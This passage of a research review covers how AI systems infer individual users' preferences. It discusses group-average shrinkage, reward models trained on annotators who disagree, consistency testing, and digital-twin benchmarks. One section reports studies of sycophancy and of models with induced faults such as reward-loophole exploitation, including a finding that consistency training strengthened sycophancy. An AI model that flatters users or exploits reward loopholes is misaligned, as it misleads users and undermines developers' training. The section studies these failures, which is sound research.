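If the adviser knows Mara's profile, it can shrink its estimate towards the average of her group. System C associates 25 with finance consultants and 70 with parents in part-time jobs. With these figures as the group averages and the variances within each group unchanged, the estimate after one cue of 80 is 36 for a consultant and 72 for a parent. After sixteen such cues, the estimates are 69 and 78, so the difference between the two profiles falls from 36 points to 9.

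Wainer (2000) illustrates the same effect with Kelley's equation. Two people with identical test scores get different estimates of their true scores if they belong to groups with different averages. This can be good statistics and still seem unfair to the person from the lower-scoring group.

Group averages do carry information. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) found that demographic details and a person's earlier statements both tended to improve predictions of their other beliefs, and that using both together worked best in most categories. For sports and entertainment, demographics added little, while earlier statements still helped.

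A stereotype may misstate a group's average, and it may also make the group's members seem more alike than they are. The second error is probably harder to correct, because it reduces the weight given to individual evidence. If the adviser assumes that consultants' values have a standard deviation of only 5, the weight on sixteen cues falls from 0.80 to 0.31. The estimate for Mara is then about 42, even though the adviser has used all sixteen cues.

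In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for representing human disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) accept pooling to stabilise estimates for small groups if researchers state their assumptions. They also recommend checking questions that different groups answer similarly, since a model that invents differences there amplifies stereotypes. Experiments with demographic profiles measure how much a model's estimates shift towards a group's average or stereotype.

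### Behaviour that fits several sets of preferences

More cues help only if their errors average out to zero. Suppose the cues are Mara's own choices, and she stays late most Fridays because she finds it hard to refuse her manager. An adviser that assumes she does what she likes might read these choices as a value of 30. After 16 such cues its estimate is 32, and after 64 it is about 31. The adviser becomes more confident as its estimate moves further from her true value of 80.

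Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is very general. They describe a person as a reward function, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

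For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The proof is short: take a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Since the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, further observation can't help. Several explanations fit Mara's Fridays equally well:

| What Mara values | How she turns it into choices | What she does |
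|---|---|---|
| Money far more than free time | She chooses what is best for her | Stays late |
| Free time far more than money | She gives in to her manager | Stays late |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine | Stays late |
| Leaving early | She always does what she likes least | Stays late |

An adviser that settles on the first explanation will describe Mara's preferences the same way however the question is reworded. It may also correctly predict that she will stay late next Friday, so even comparing its predictions with her withheld choices could miss the error. Asking Mara what she wants would help, but her answer is also behaviour, and to use it the adviser must assume that she knows her own preferences and reports them honestly.

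Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Most people would call that effect a bias and paying more for better chocolate a preference, but an observer could not tell which is which from the payments alone. Without any such assumption, an assistant cannot rule out an outcome at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

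Armstrong and Mindermann argue that absurd explanations like the third are among the simplest, so choosing the simplest explanation may not lead to the true one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to that length, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

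This part of their argument is weaker, because they offer only qualitative reasons for thinking the true explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, and they call the claim a conjecture. Human values could be very complex and still be part of the shortest program that generates human behaviour. A similar argument would seem to show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's starting conditions, which few physicists would accept. In practice, any sensible developer would assume that people mostly pursue what they value, which rules out the last two rows of the table. The difficult choice is between the first two, and a general preference for simplicity might well favour the wrong one.

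Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the usual compromise, which treats people as rational apart from random noise, fails when mistakes are systematic. For example, Mara's late Fridays all have the same cause, but each one looks like new evidence that she prefers work.

Even a perfectly rational person's choices can be ambiguous. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone do not jointly determine a person's rewards, their beliefs about consequences and how much they care about the future. Someone may accept a dull job because they enjoy it or because they expect it to lead to a better one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even when an observer knows the person's beliefs and concern for the future, choices do not determine a part of the reward that depends on the situation and not on the action. Watching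 the person in a second environment, where actions have sufficiently different consequences, can remove most of that ambiguity, but it may not help if the person's rationality is also in doubt.

Recent work makes more specific assumptions about human error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who choose badly at first but improve with experience. It proves that some methods can recover useful information about such a person's preferences, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This assumption would help with Mara only if she were gradually learning to refuse her manager.

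### Reward models trained on people who disagree

Many chat assistants are trained on human feedback before any particular user talks to them. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give preferred answers higher scores, and further training makes the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

Hidden context is anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's income or values. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when hidden context affects the comparisons, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a random annotator prefers it to another answer.

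Suppose three equally large groups of annotators compare four answers to the question "What matters most in a job?" One group ranks "pay" first, one "free time" and one "security", but all three rank "it depends on your priorities" second. That answer beats each of the others in two thirds of comparisons. If the groups' remaining choices balance out, each of the other answers wins only 44% of its comparisons. The reward model therefore gives the highest score to an answer that is no group's first choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that critics of the Borda count have long objected to this advantage for bland answers.

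The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 point to each of them, while it is worth 20 points to each of the others. Its average value is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per user, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. A model trained on numerical ratings of usefulness would learn to include it.

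Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking normally matches the ranking by average utility. But they also prove that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone, even an unlimited number of them. Giving extreme preferences little weight can be an advantage, since the people who care most may want something dangerous.

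The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. In this ideal case, the model at least preserves any preference that all annotators share, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on this property. Halpern and colleagues report that the guarantee can fail in models that calculate scores from a limited set of features, as practical systems must. Such a model can rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that even in the ideal case, the Borda count can pass over an answer that would beat every other answer in a head-to-head vote.

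The result explains how a model default can arise in Mara's case. The reward model's input usually includes the conversation, so if she says she wants Fridays free, that preference need not be hidden context. If she says little about herself, the assistant falls back on answers that suited the annotators as a group. This default tends to stay the same when she rewords her question, because rewording does not change who the annotators were or what they preferred.

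Collecting a second comparison from each annotator could help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each is.

Developers can also train the reward model to report a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a data set in which some annotators had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of their method, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness judgements alone, and 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness judgements alone. The figure fell to 53% when the two were mixed, which revealed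 the conflict even though the model had no information about which standard each annotator had used. A wide range shows the developer that people disagree about an answer, but not which side Mara is on.

Other methods try to keep different preferences apart. *MiCRo* (2025) combines reward models for different subpopulations and weights them according to the prompt. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgements about humanitarian aid, does something similar with recorded characteristics of the people and cases, because a single reward fitted to many cultures might yield a rule that none of them holds. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of basic reward functions from many annotators and represents each person by a set of weights on them, so a new user needs to make only a few comparisons. But if those comparisons are few and noisy, the best estimate of the user's weights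 will again lie close to the average.

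## Experiments that reword, reorder and resample

### The case for training models to be consistent

Consistency tests miss steady errors, but they catch other serious faults, and some researchers want developers to train models to pass them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most general case in *Position*. They argue that several failures of language models persist because developers train and grade each answer separately, even though many faults become visible only when someone compares answers to related questions.

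Pres and colleagues' main example is sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. A model might praise an essay for a user who says they like it and criticise the same essay for a user who says they don't. Either review might look reasonable alone, but comparing them shows that the model's verdict depended on the user's attitude. Pres and colleagues also list over-personalisation to individual users among the failures their approach would address.

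Pres and colleagues propose a consistency function, which takes a set of related prompts with the model's answers and returns 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training then raises the average score. Paraphrased prompts should get equivalent answers, but users who state different preferences may need different ones. They expect this to be practical because judging whether two answers agree is usually easier than writing a correct answer, and often requires no external source of truth.

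For preference inference, this framework allows stricter tests than paraphrasing does. A developer could require the estimate of how much Mara values free time to fall if she adds that she has a large mortgage. An adviser that returns 40 for everyone would fail, but one that lowered its estimate from 40 to 38 would pass, because the requirement applies only to the direction of the change, not the level of the estimate.

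Pres and colleagues also apply the framework to models that serve groups with different values. Users with the same profile should get consistent answers that satisfy their group's principles, and users with different profiles should get different answers where those principles conflict. Pres and colleagues say this would make it easier to notice when a model has collapsed to an "average" policy. That is true, but only because the group's principles are a standard from outside the model. Requiring agreement within a profile could do harm if the profile is coarse, because it would reward a system for treating Mara like every other finance consultant.

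In their position paper, Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be perfectly consistent and still useless. To prevent this, they would combine the consistency score with an ordinary training objective based on ground-truth data or rewards. This is a good safeguard for factual questions but a weaker one for preferences, because the usual rewards reflect what annotators preferred as a group and may pull the model back towards the same default.

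Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found evidence that consistency training can also make some faults worse. They tested it on models with four kinds of deliberately induced fault. The training suppressed some brittle faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a reward, but strengthened more coherent ones, especially sycophancy. The effect depended on which behaviours stayed stable when the training procedure changed the prompts. If every version of a prompt contains the user's opinion, for example, sycophantic answers will agree with each other. Faults that arise in ordinary development may respond differently from induced ones. But projecting the population's average preferences onto a user is also stable under rewording, so training on paraphrases alone would not remove that error.

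### Testing what a model thinks a person would pay

Consistency tests are most useful when they compare different questions that should lead to the same answer. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did this with estimates of willingness to pay in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave a language model a short description of someone's preferences, for example that a traveller mainly wants a short trip, and asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some decision systems use such estimates to fit a utility function, which assigns a value to every option, and then choose the option with the highest value. This approach makes sense only if a single utility function can reproduce the model's answers.

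The main check is an exchange test. Suppose flight A costs $300 and flight B costs $360. When the researchers ask about each flight separately, the model's estimates of the most the traveller would pay are $400 for A and $520 for B. Buying A would leave the traveller $100 better off and buying B $160, so B is the better deal by $60. The researchers also show the model both offers and ask how much B's price would have to change to make the traveller indifferent between them. The answer should be an increase of $60. If the model's answer is an increase of $10, the two methods disagree by $50.

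A disagreement of this kind sets a minimum on the model's error. If the traveller has a fixed value in dollars for each flight, at least one of the two answers must be wrong by $25 or more. When the answers agree, the error could still be any size, because both could be wrong by the same amount.

Ford and colleagues also ran a path test. They compared a direct answer about two offers with the sum of the answers along a chain of intermediate offers, which should be equal if the answers are consistent. Each of the 300 questions had one fixed wording, and they averaged 15 answers to each, which removed much of the random variation. They then found the set of dollar values that best fitted all the averages and measured the remaining error.

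The table gives this remaining error as a percentage of typical listed prices. Its last two columns cover 48 exchange tests per model. A test failed if the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement excluded zero, and a choice counted as reversed if the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Exchange tests failed | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
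| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

No model's answers fitted a single utility function throughout. Ford and colleagues tested each model on nine combinations of product and preference description. Five models failed in all nine, and Qwen failed in four. Qwen also failed the fewest exchange tests, possibly because its answers varied more, which made disagreements harder to establish statistically. However, it had the largest error for hotels.

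The reversed choices matter most in practice. In up to one comparison in eight, an agent relying on the model's estimates would have bought a different product if its developer had used the other question. The path test produced smaller disagreements and few reversals, although in a small additional experiment the error was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with 2.

The large hotel errors should be interpreted with some caution. The hotel questions covered only three kinds of room, rated 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars, at $100, $550 or $1,000 a night, so some of the offers were odd. Ford and colleagues say differences in design prevent a controlled comparison between the three products. Their test also assumes that an extra dollar always matters equally to the buyer, so it doesn't allow for a tight budget. People also answer such questions inconsistently, which raises doubts about whether they hold one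 fixed value at all. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether the models are any worse than people.

Ford and colleagues conclude that developers should check a model's preference judgements against those of real people where possible. They stress that their test measures coherence, not accuracy for the person described. The test also fits a separate set of values for each preference description, so a model that ignored the descriptions and valued every flight for an average traveller could pass both when the person described cares mostly about price and when they care mostly about time.

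### From a change of wording to a change of task

Ordinary paraphrases can reveal faults too. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, with five human-checked paraphrases of each. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "neither". GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to wording than DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were the most stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also highly consistent across paraphrases, but its judgements differed from the other models' more often.

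That last result would be a problem if the questions were about a particular user, such as Mara, because two models that always give contradictory answers about her could both pass the test.

A model can also give stable answers when a question is paraphrased but change them when the task around the question changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) examined this with five models and more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. The models chose, for instance, which of two countries has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy, either when asked directly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

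The researchers compared how wording, temperature and context affected the country rankings of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Paraphrasing changed the rankings significantly in 3 of 30 comparisons, or 10%. Changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Changing the context did so in 22 of 60, or 37%, the same rate as for all five models together.

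In a further experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as receiving money, saving animals and preventing deaths. The overall ranking barely depended on the context, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

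The study measured the models' own preferences, not their estimates of a user's, so it is only indirect evidence about preference inference. It does suggest that testers should vary the task. If an adviser gives a stable estimate of Mara's preferences in a chat, a tester still doesn't know whether it would use the same estimate while drafting her reply to an employer. Adding tasks to the test would reveal errors that depend on the task, just as swapping the order of two answers reveals a preference for whichever comes first.

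Some changes between contexts are appropriate. If Mara asked an adviser to draft a polite refusal of the better-paid job, her request would be good evidence about her values, and the adviser should raise its estimate. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in the models' preferences from changes in what the models inferred that users expected.

### Stable errors in questions with known answers

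Checking whether stable answers are wrong is easiest where a correct answer exists. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. They recorded each model's answer at temperature 0, then drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if any of them differed in meaning.

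They counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, which ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes as models grow. If a small model gave self-consistent wrong answers to 10% of questions and inconsistent ones to 20%, a third of its errors would be self-consistent. If a larger model still made self-consistent errors on 10% of questions but inconsistent ones on only 5%, the share would be two thirds. The larger model would make fewer errors overall, but repeated sampling would miss a larger share of them.

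The study covered older and mostly much smaller models, so it is uncertain whether this pattern continues in today's strongest ones. Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suggest it could be common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

They then tested methods for detecting wrong answers. One of these, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. A wide spread suggests an error. The researchers scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

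| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own judgement of whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than guessing at detecting the self-consistent errors. These errors barely vary across samples, while some correct answers vary a little, so it rates those correct answers as more likely to be wrong.

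Part of this result follows from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which repeated samples agreed, so a method that looks for disagreement had little chance of finding them. The other methods don't compare samples, so their results are more informative. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, including the probe, a small classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal activity. Asking the model whether its answer was true did little better than guessing. This suggests that stable errors also look much like correct answers in the model's internal activity.

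An adviser's answer of 40 for Mara is also wrong and the same in every sample. But a model with better knowledge of the world could avoid trivia errors, while an adviser could know everything about the population and still misjudge Mara. There is therefore even less reason to expect larger models to remove this kind of error, unless they also make better use of what she has told them.

### Consistency and medical mistakes

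Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) make the stronger claim, in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, that more consistent models make more mistakes. They measured whether a model applies a concept the same way when it produces something and when it evaluates the result. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then has to solve its own question. Together, the tests covered 10 models and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction (heart attack).

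For the medical part of the study, Mancoridis and Hitzig used clinical cases with mistakes that physicians had confirmed. They measured how often each model repeated those mistakes for each medical concept, across 440 combinations of model and concept. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on a standard medical examination. In the fitted equation, going from chance-level to perfect consistency roughly triples the odds of repeating a mistake.

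This is weaker evidence than 440 observations might suggest, because the association comes from differences between the 10 models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for correlation between observations from the same model, the p-value was 0.036, and p-values calculated this way are often too low with so few groups. When they compared concepts within each model, the association almost disappeared (p = 0.66). Someone testing a single system therefore couldn't use its consistency on a concept to predict where it would make mistakes.

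A model's tendency to readily approve whatever it reads may explain both results. A model with this tendency will approve its own output, which raises its consistency score in many of these tests, and it may also approve an incomplete diagnosis. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. The association weakened substantially when they left out the test of whether a model will produce a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then recognise it as such.

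The study's measure also differs from the usual consistency tests, which compare a model's answers to reworded questions. It compares a model's output with the model's own judgement of that output. The study doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it less accurate, and it doesn't directly address preferences. But it is evidence against using consistency scores to choose the safer of two models, because the more consistent models in these data tended to be less accurate.

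### Checking one model against another

A different model might detect stable errors that a model misses in its own answers. Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely make the same stable errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

They used this to improve the probe. A second model processes the question and the first model's answer, and another small classifier, trained on the second model's internal states, estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, the AUROC for self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Of the four second models compared, a larger one from a different family helped most, but even models with 3 billion parameters helped somewhat.

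The same method is difficult to apply to preferences because the classifiers learned from answers that the researchers had already marked as right or wrong. To train a similar detector for preferences, a developer would need ground truth from many individual users, and a second model can't replace that evidence.

The other problem, noted earlier, is that models trained on much the same text may share their errors about people. A trivia question has many possible wrong answers, so two models that make independent mistakes will seldom give the same one. But when two models have little information about Mara, the population average is an obvious estimate for both.

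In the earlier example, the odds that an inference was right rather than steadily wrong were 4 to 3 after a consistency test. Suppose a second model agrees with a right inference 90% of the time. If it agreed with a steadily wrong one 9.6% of the time, the rate borrowed from Tan and colleagues' trivia result, agreement would raise the odds to 12.5 to 1, a 93% probability that the inference is right rather than steadily wrong. If shared averages and stereotypes made it agree with a steadily wrong inference 80% of the time, agreement would raise the odds to only 1.5 to 1, a 60% probability.

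None of these studies measured the true rate for inferences about individual users, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies in which leading models made highly correlated mistakes. Trhlik and colleagues found that, relative to their own averages, all five models shifted towards Global South countries when writing a video script and towards Global North countries when answering the bare question. They also describe earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues in which the utilities of different model families converged. However, Trhlik and colleagues' models differed in which group of countries they favoured overall on subjective questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often disagreed with the other models in Alhetelah and Ahmad's study.

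A second model is therefore probably better at revealing errors that come from one model's default than errors from the population average or a common stereotype. Disagreement is useful in any case. If one adviser returns 40 for Mara and another returns 75, at least one is wrong by at least 17.5 points, so the system has a good reason to ask her. Agreement is more informative when it is far from what both models would return for a stranger. If both return 40 for an unknown person and 75 for Mara, a shared average can't explain the 75. Both may be right about her, or both may have misinterpreted the same evidence in the same way, as two assistants might with an album full of golf photos.

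## Comparing predictions with people's own answers

A second model's estimate of Mara's values is also an estimate, so a tester has to ask her to find out whether it is right. Researchers who build digital twins do this with hundreds or thousands of people. They collect many answers from each person, withhold some as ground truth and give the rest to a language model. The model predicts the withheld answers, and the researchers compare its predictions with what the person said. Unlike comparing two of a system's own estimates, this can reveal bias.

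The resulting score means little without a baseline and a retest ceiling to compare it with. The baseline is the score of a system that knows little or nothing about the person. The retest ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given that people sometimes change their answers. Researchers usually estimate the ceiling by asking people the same questions again some weeks later, which may put it too low. For example, if Mara would say yes to a question on 80% of days, her answers on two different days agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a system that always predicts yes agrees with her 80% of the time.

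### The first large studies

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues (2024) built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They put each transcript, about 6,500 words long, into a language model's prompt and had the model answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief on the project, the agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. The 85% is the agents' rate of agreement divided by people's agreement with themselves, so if people repeated 80 of every 100 answers, the agents would have matched 68.

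Much of that score did not depend on the interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports a score of about 70% for agents given only demographic details. The gap is smaller in the revised results that Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) cite in *Synthetic Personalities*: 83% with the interview, 86% with the interview and survey answers, and 74% with demographics alone. The interview data are not public, so outsiders can't tell how closely the interviews overlapped with the survey. If the interviewer had asked someone about their politics, the agent could repeat the answer without inferring anything.

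*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a public dataset for such tests. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three sessions, on topics including demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The researchers withheld the answers to 88 of these questions, which came from 16 classic experiments on errors of judgement and a pricing study in which people decided whether to buy 40 products. The participants answered the same 88 questions again in a fourth session.

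The twins' predictions were 71.72% accurate and people's own second answers (the retest) were 81.72% accurate, a ratio of about 88%. Random guessing was 59.17% accurate, which is already 72% of the retest figure. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and the retest is 100, the twins score 56, since (71.72 − 59.17)/(81.72 − 59.17) is 0.56. Even this score overstates their performance, because random guessing doesn't take into account how people usually answer.

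On some questions, all the twins gave the same answer. In one experiment, every twin chose the safer of two lotteries, while the human participants were much more evenly split. In another, about 45% of people refused a vaccine that carried a risk of death, but only 4% of the twins did.

Average errors are just as hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) built twins of 88 online workers and report an average error of 1.22 points on a seven-point scale, which they describe as a high degree of accuracy. Choosing the midpoint every time would give an average error of 1.71 points if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, but only 0.67 if they were spread evenly over the middle three points. The twins' predictions could therefore be much better or much worse than guesses made without knowing anything about the worker.

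### New questions for the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, added the missing baselines. The team, based mostly at Columbia University, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies and preregistered them, recording the outcomes and basic analyses in advance. The studies had 1,784 participants in total and covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, willingness to share a news article and the likelihood of applying for a particular job. Each person's twin was a copy of GPT-4.1 prompted with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, and it answered the same new questions as the person.

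Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the twins' and people's answers, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers to each question, then averaged these correlations over the questions.

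| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model with no information about the person is nearly as accurate as one with the full record. The full record adds 0.014 to the score, and demographic details alone add 0.012. The difference of 0.002 is not statistically significant (p = 0.37). If a company reported only that its twins were 75% accurate, customers could not tell that a generic model scores 73%.

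The correlations show a clearer benefit from the full record, so the twins did learn something about who would answer higher than whom. Peng and colleagues still call 0.197 modest and compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. Part of the weakness comes from random error in people's answers. If those answers had a reliability coefficient of 0.6, for instance, the correlation without that error would be about 0.25. (The model without personal information has a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

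Peng and colleagues also varied the model and its settings, and GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 had the highest correlation, 0.232. At that temperature, the twins would pass a repeated-sampling test even though they capture the differences between people only weakly.

### Correlation across questions and across people

Peng and colleagues calculated the 0.197 correlation across participants for each question. Park and colleagues report a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each participant. The hypothetical example below adds two questions to the earlier ones for Mara, Jonas and Priya. The twins use no information about these three people and predict each question's mean answer for everyone.

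| | Mara | Jonas | Priya | Prediction for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free time over salary | 80 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Job security over interesting work | 50 | 65 | 65 | 60 |
| Importance of an honest manager | 90 | 95 | 85 | 90 |
| Willingness to work unpaid overtime | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Across questions, the correlation between each person's answers and the predictions is 0.79 for Mara, 1.00 for Jonas and 0.89 for Priya. These correlations are high because nearly everyone wants an honest manager and hardly anyone wants unpaid overtime.

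The correlation across people compares the three answers in one row with the three predictions for that row. Here the predictions in each row are identical, so the correlation is undefined, which Peng and colleagues count as zero. The twins could even rank the three people in exactly the wrong order on one question with little effect on the correlations across questions. If they predicted 35 for Mara, 40 for Jonas and 45 for Priya on free time, those correlations would still be 0.75, 1.00 and 0.86.

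Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same contrast in real data when they ran six other models on the withheld questions in Twin-2K-500. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. These weak correlations across people were not apparent from the models' accuracy, which was between 67.8% and 72.0%.

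A correlation across people is also an incomplete measure, because it ignores whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that know only the demographics might predict 3 for both, and twins with full records might predict 3 and 5. Both pairs of predictions are off by one point on average, but only the second pair gets the order right. A full record can therefore improve the correlation while leaving the accuracy almost unchanged. An adviser that has to decide whether Mara's value is above or below 50 needs to know more than how she ranks against other people.

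### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five groups:

- Insufficient individuation means that the twins differ too little from each other. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping means relying too much on demographic details. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers were on average 0.132 away from those of a twin with only the person's demographics, but 0.252 away from the person's own.
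- Representation bias means that the twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. They did better for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and religious habits.
- Ideological bias means that the twins' opinions lean in a particular direction. They trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive.
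- Hyper-rationality means that the twins know too much and reason too well. They tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions, and they didn't reproduce some well-known human inconsistencies in choosing between products.

The first two errors resemble projecting the model default and projecting a group stereotype, and the twins made them despite having hundreds of answers from the person. The last two are also steady errors, because they push many people's predictions in the same direction.

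The evidence for the first two is less conclusive than it looks. Cronbach's result implies that to minimise squared error, a predictor whose correlation with the truth is about 0.2 should have only about a fifth of people's spread. A good predictor with weak evidence would therefore produce a narrow spread. Peng and colleagues propose to measure progress by whether twins' answers vary as much as people's. That is a sensible goal for simulating a population, but pursuing it alone could make predictions for individuals worse. When Zhang and Ma adjusted twins' answers to match the distribution of people's answers, the correlations across people fell.

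Some of the 0.252 distance in the second item comes from people's own inconsistency. Their repeated answers in Twin-2K-500 differed by about 0.18 on the same scale, although that figure comes from different questions. The two kinds of twin also share a base model, which brings their answers closer together whether or not either relies on a stereotype. The near-identical accuracy of full and demographic twins is better evidence than these distances that the extra answers made little difference.

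### A German panel with better results

Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained much stronger results with the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. Using three small open-weights models, they built twins of 500 participants from 38 demographic details and up to 728 other answers per person, then tested them on 183 withheld questions. The best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the figure in the mega-study, and the best accuracy was 0.788.

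Personal information also made a larger difference. In one series of tests, the model Qwen 3 scored 0.65 to 0.66 with no information about the person, 0.706 with demographic details and 0.762 with the full record. Going from demographics to the full record added 8.6 percentage points on the third of questions where the model with no personal information did worst, and 2.2 points on the third where it did best. The full record therefore helped these twins predict more than the typical answer. Insufficient individuation was not universal either. The spread of Qwen's answers was on average 99% of the spread of people's answers, although Gemma 4's was only 88%.

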